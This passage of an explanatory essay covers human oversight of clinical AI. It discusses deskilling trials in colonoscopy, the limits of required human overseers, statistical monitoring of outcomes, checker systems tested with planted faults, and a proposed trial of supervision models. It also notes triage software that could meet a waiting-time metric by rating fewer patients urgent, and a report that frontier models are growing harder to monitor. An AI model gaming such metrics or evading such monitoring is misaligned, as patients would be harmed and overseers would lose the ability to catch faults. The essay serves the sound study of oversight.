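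The study did not assign doctors to AI at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research rather than as proof.

A later trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

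| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. But the trial could have missed a real loss, because the results for experienced doctors are consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

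Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference. They tested doctors after taking the AI away, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. The loss may therefore fade once people do all the work themselves again. That would reassure a hospital that planned to return triage to its staff over several months, but it would be less reassuring for supervision, because a supervisor has to judge the machine while it is still doing the work.

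Even a lasting loss of skill would not show that clinics should give up AI. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a clinic's AI nearly always worked, its doctors could lose some skill and still find more adenomas overall. But a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided is probably also worse at noticing the ones the AI misses.

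### Can required overseers do the job?

Laws that require a person to oversee an algorithm depend on that person being able to catch its mistakes. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded from the available research that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then review and approve the agency's case.

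Experiments with doctors partly support this pessimism. Sánchez reports that doctors reading medical images became much less accurate when an AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Bad advice also misled doctors trained in AI literacy, which casts doubt on rules that rely on overseers knowing that they tend to trust the machine too much. In the kidney trial described earlier, however, bad advice almost never led doctors to abandon a correct answer, perhaps because they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

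None of these experiments tested officials who oversee a government algorithm for years. Such officials would know the system better than the participants did, but they would also have more time to get used to it and lose their own skills.

A fault can also go unnoticed by everyone who uses a system. Sánchez describes software that clinicians were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that the software ranked a patient with sepsis above one without sepsis only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Staff had not noticed the problem in routine use. Each could see only a few results, while the evaluators could compare many predictions with what later happened to the patients.

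Supervision may also be getting harder as AI improves. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Moving tasks back and forth

Under dynamic allocation, tasks move between people and machines as conditions change. A triage nurse might set most urgency levels on a quiet night and hand more to the software during a rush. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* mentions better performance and awareness as possible benefits, but reports that the nuclear regulator's guidance doesn't adequately cover what should trigger a shift or how operators' roles should change.

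The early experiments Bainbridge reviewed gave mixed results. People controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. This suggests that machines should take on more as the workload rises. But in another study, people let the computer make most of the assignments when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. Bainbridge adds that people have to know which tasks the computer is currently handling. Otherwise the waiting room might go unwatched because the nurse thought the software was watching it.

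If the machine is only as good as the nurse, giving her more to do on quiet nights doesn't make patients' care worse and may keep her informed, but if the machine is better, each task moved back to her lowers the quality of the work. Dynamic allocation also leaves open who decides when to move a task. If the software controls this, the nurse can take over only when it transfers a task to her, so a fault in the program could keep her out.

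### Required practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if managers rejected that idea. A simulator can show people events that are too rare to encounter at work. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so training has to teach general problem-solving as well as particular responses.

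The Polish study suggests that some practice may not be enough to maintain a skill, since the doctors were still examining patients without AI when their detection rate fell. The Norwegian results suggest that full-time practice might restore whatever they had lost. Neither study shows how much practice a supervisor needs.

Practice on real patients also causes extra harm once the machine is better. If nurses ran the triage desk one day a week and seriously harmed 3 patients in every 1,000 where the software would harm 2, about nine more patients a year would be seriously harmed. Nurses could avoid this by practicing on past cases and comparing their answers with what happened to the patients. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because operators so rarely have to step in. A hospital under pressure to cut costs might still be tempted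 to drop such training, especially if the software had worked well for years.

Practice will not make nurses better at checking than a machine that already surpasses them, but it could help them understand a fault the machine has found and decide what to do about it.

### Tasks that keep people informed

A hospital could also leave part of the real work with nurses permanently. In the two experiments with the steepest losses, the losses came when the machine took over choosing actions, which gives some support for letting people keep a share of those choices. The 1951 report recommended active work for much the same reason.

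The tasks people keep affect how well they can supervise the rest. Bainbridge points out that operators notice odd behavior in the readings they use for their own work, but may be no better than anyone else at noticing changes in other readings. A nurse who only fits sensors would learn to spot a loose strap but would learn little about urgency levels. She would learn much more about the decisions she has to supervise if she set the level herself for a random sample of patients before seeing the software's answer.

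The sample can be small, and the nurse's mistakes harm nobody if the hospital uses the software's answer for the patient's care. The hospital could also compare her independent answers with the software's, and a sudden rise in disagreements could reveal a fault even if she were less accurate than the software.

### Control over goals and limits

People can also control what the system aims for, what it may do and whether it stays in use, instead of trying to judge its individual decisions. Sánchez describes an AI system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. In a trial of 900 people, it met the Food and Drug Administration's preset accuracy targets with no specialist checking its answers at the point of care. People controlled the standard it had to meet without reading every image.

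This kind of control can reveal faults that nobody at the desk would notice. Suppose the triage software's rate of serious harm rises from 2 to 3 per 1,000 patients. If 20 nurses share the hospital's 60,000 patients a year, each sees 250 a month. Each nurse would then see three seriously harmed patients every four months instead of two, which is too small a change to notice.

Across the whole hospital, the average would rise from 10 harmed patients a month to 15. An alarm set at 17 would go off by mistake in about 3% of months and catch the fault in its first month only about a third of the time. If 20 such hospitals pooled their results, their combined monthly average would rise from 200 to 300, and the change would be hard to miss.

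Supervisors can make this comparison even when the software is better at triage than they are. But they need reliable records of what happened to patients, and they need to have chosen the right things to measure. A hospital that tracked only the waiting times of urgent patients would not notice if the software kept those times short by rating fewer patients urgent. Someone who had never worked at a triage desk might not anticipate this problem.

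Counting results is also slow. By the time the 20 hospitals saw the change, about 100 more patients would have suffered serious harm. Faults that could do great damage at once need limits that apply automatically. Bainbridge took the same view of failures that develop within seconds. She argued that the plant should not be built if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

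### Machines that check machines

A machine can continuously check every decision, which is the part of supervision that people do worst. The simplest such check is a fixed barrier like the one proposed for air traffic in 1951. For example, a short program could block triage software from rating a patient with chest pain as less urgent than level 2, however the software reached its decision. People can understand and test such a rule even if they can't follow the triage software.

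More flexible checkers can find problems that nobody has written a rule for, but they again raise Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails. A second AI system may miss the same problems as the first, and Shi and colleagues found that help from a model can make people's errors more like the model's. Supervisors therefore shouldn't rely on the checker's own account of how well it works.

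The hospital could test the checker by having engineers plant known faults in a copy of the triage software. If they planted 50 and the checker found 45, the hospital would have some idea of how much the checker misses, at least for faults of that kind. Bainbridge warned that making a computer fail artificially to keep operators alert would destroy their trust in it, but testing on a separate copy avoids this.

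If the machine is better at checking than people, it should do most of the checking. People would still have to decide how many missed faults are acceptable and what to do when the checker and the triage software disagree. They could do this without inspecting each decision, as long as the tests were independent and they could shut down either system.

### Three kinds of control

How much of this evidence counts against human control depends on what people are trying to control:

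- **Step by step.** A nurse approves each urgency level before it takes effect.
- **By exception.** The software works alone while a nurse watches and steps in when something seems wrong.
- **By setting policy.** People choose the software's goals and limits, review its results, and can change or withdraw it, but don't deal with individual patients.

Step-by-step control keeps people active, but in the experiments on combining people and AI, it usually made decisions worse when the machine was better than the people. It could still work when people and the machine are equally good, if nurses have enough time for each patient.

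The evidence counts most against control by exception, which requires people to stay alert when almost nothing happens, keep skills they rarely use, and understand an unfamiliar situation quickly. It is more realistic when a reliable alarm identifies the problem and people have time to study it, as when a patient appeals a decision.

Research on vigilance and emergency takeovers applies much less to policy control, which doesn't depend on quick reactions. The sepsis software shows that people can find a fault by studying results, but also that a faulty system can stay in use until someone does. It remains uncertain whether people can keep setting sensible policies for work none of them has ever done.

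A long trial could test this. Researchers would choose hospitals that use the same triage software with no nurse reviewing its decisions, and randomly assign each hospital one of three supervisors: a team that regularly does triage on past cases, a team with no triage experience, or an automatic monitor alone. They would run copies of the software on recorded patients, plant faults in some copies, and send the supervisors the results without saying which copies were faulty. They would count how many patients each fault would have harmed before the supervisors suspended the software, and how often the supervisors suspended a sound copy.

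The researchers would also give both human teams a new goal, such as treating severe pain sooner without missing more heart attacks, and see whether the software's decisions changed as intended. The trial would have to last several years, long enough for early enthusiasm to fade and some of the original staff to leave. If the inexperienced teams did as well as the practiced ones, people could control triage without doing it. If only the practiced teams did well, hospitals would have to keep training people in triage so that they could control it. If the automatic monitor caught faults as well as either team, the remaining reason to have human supervisors would be their right to choose the goals.
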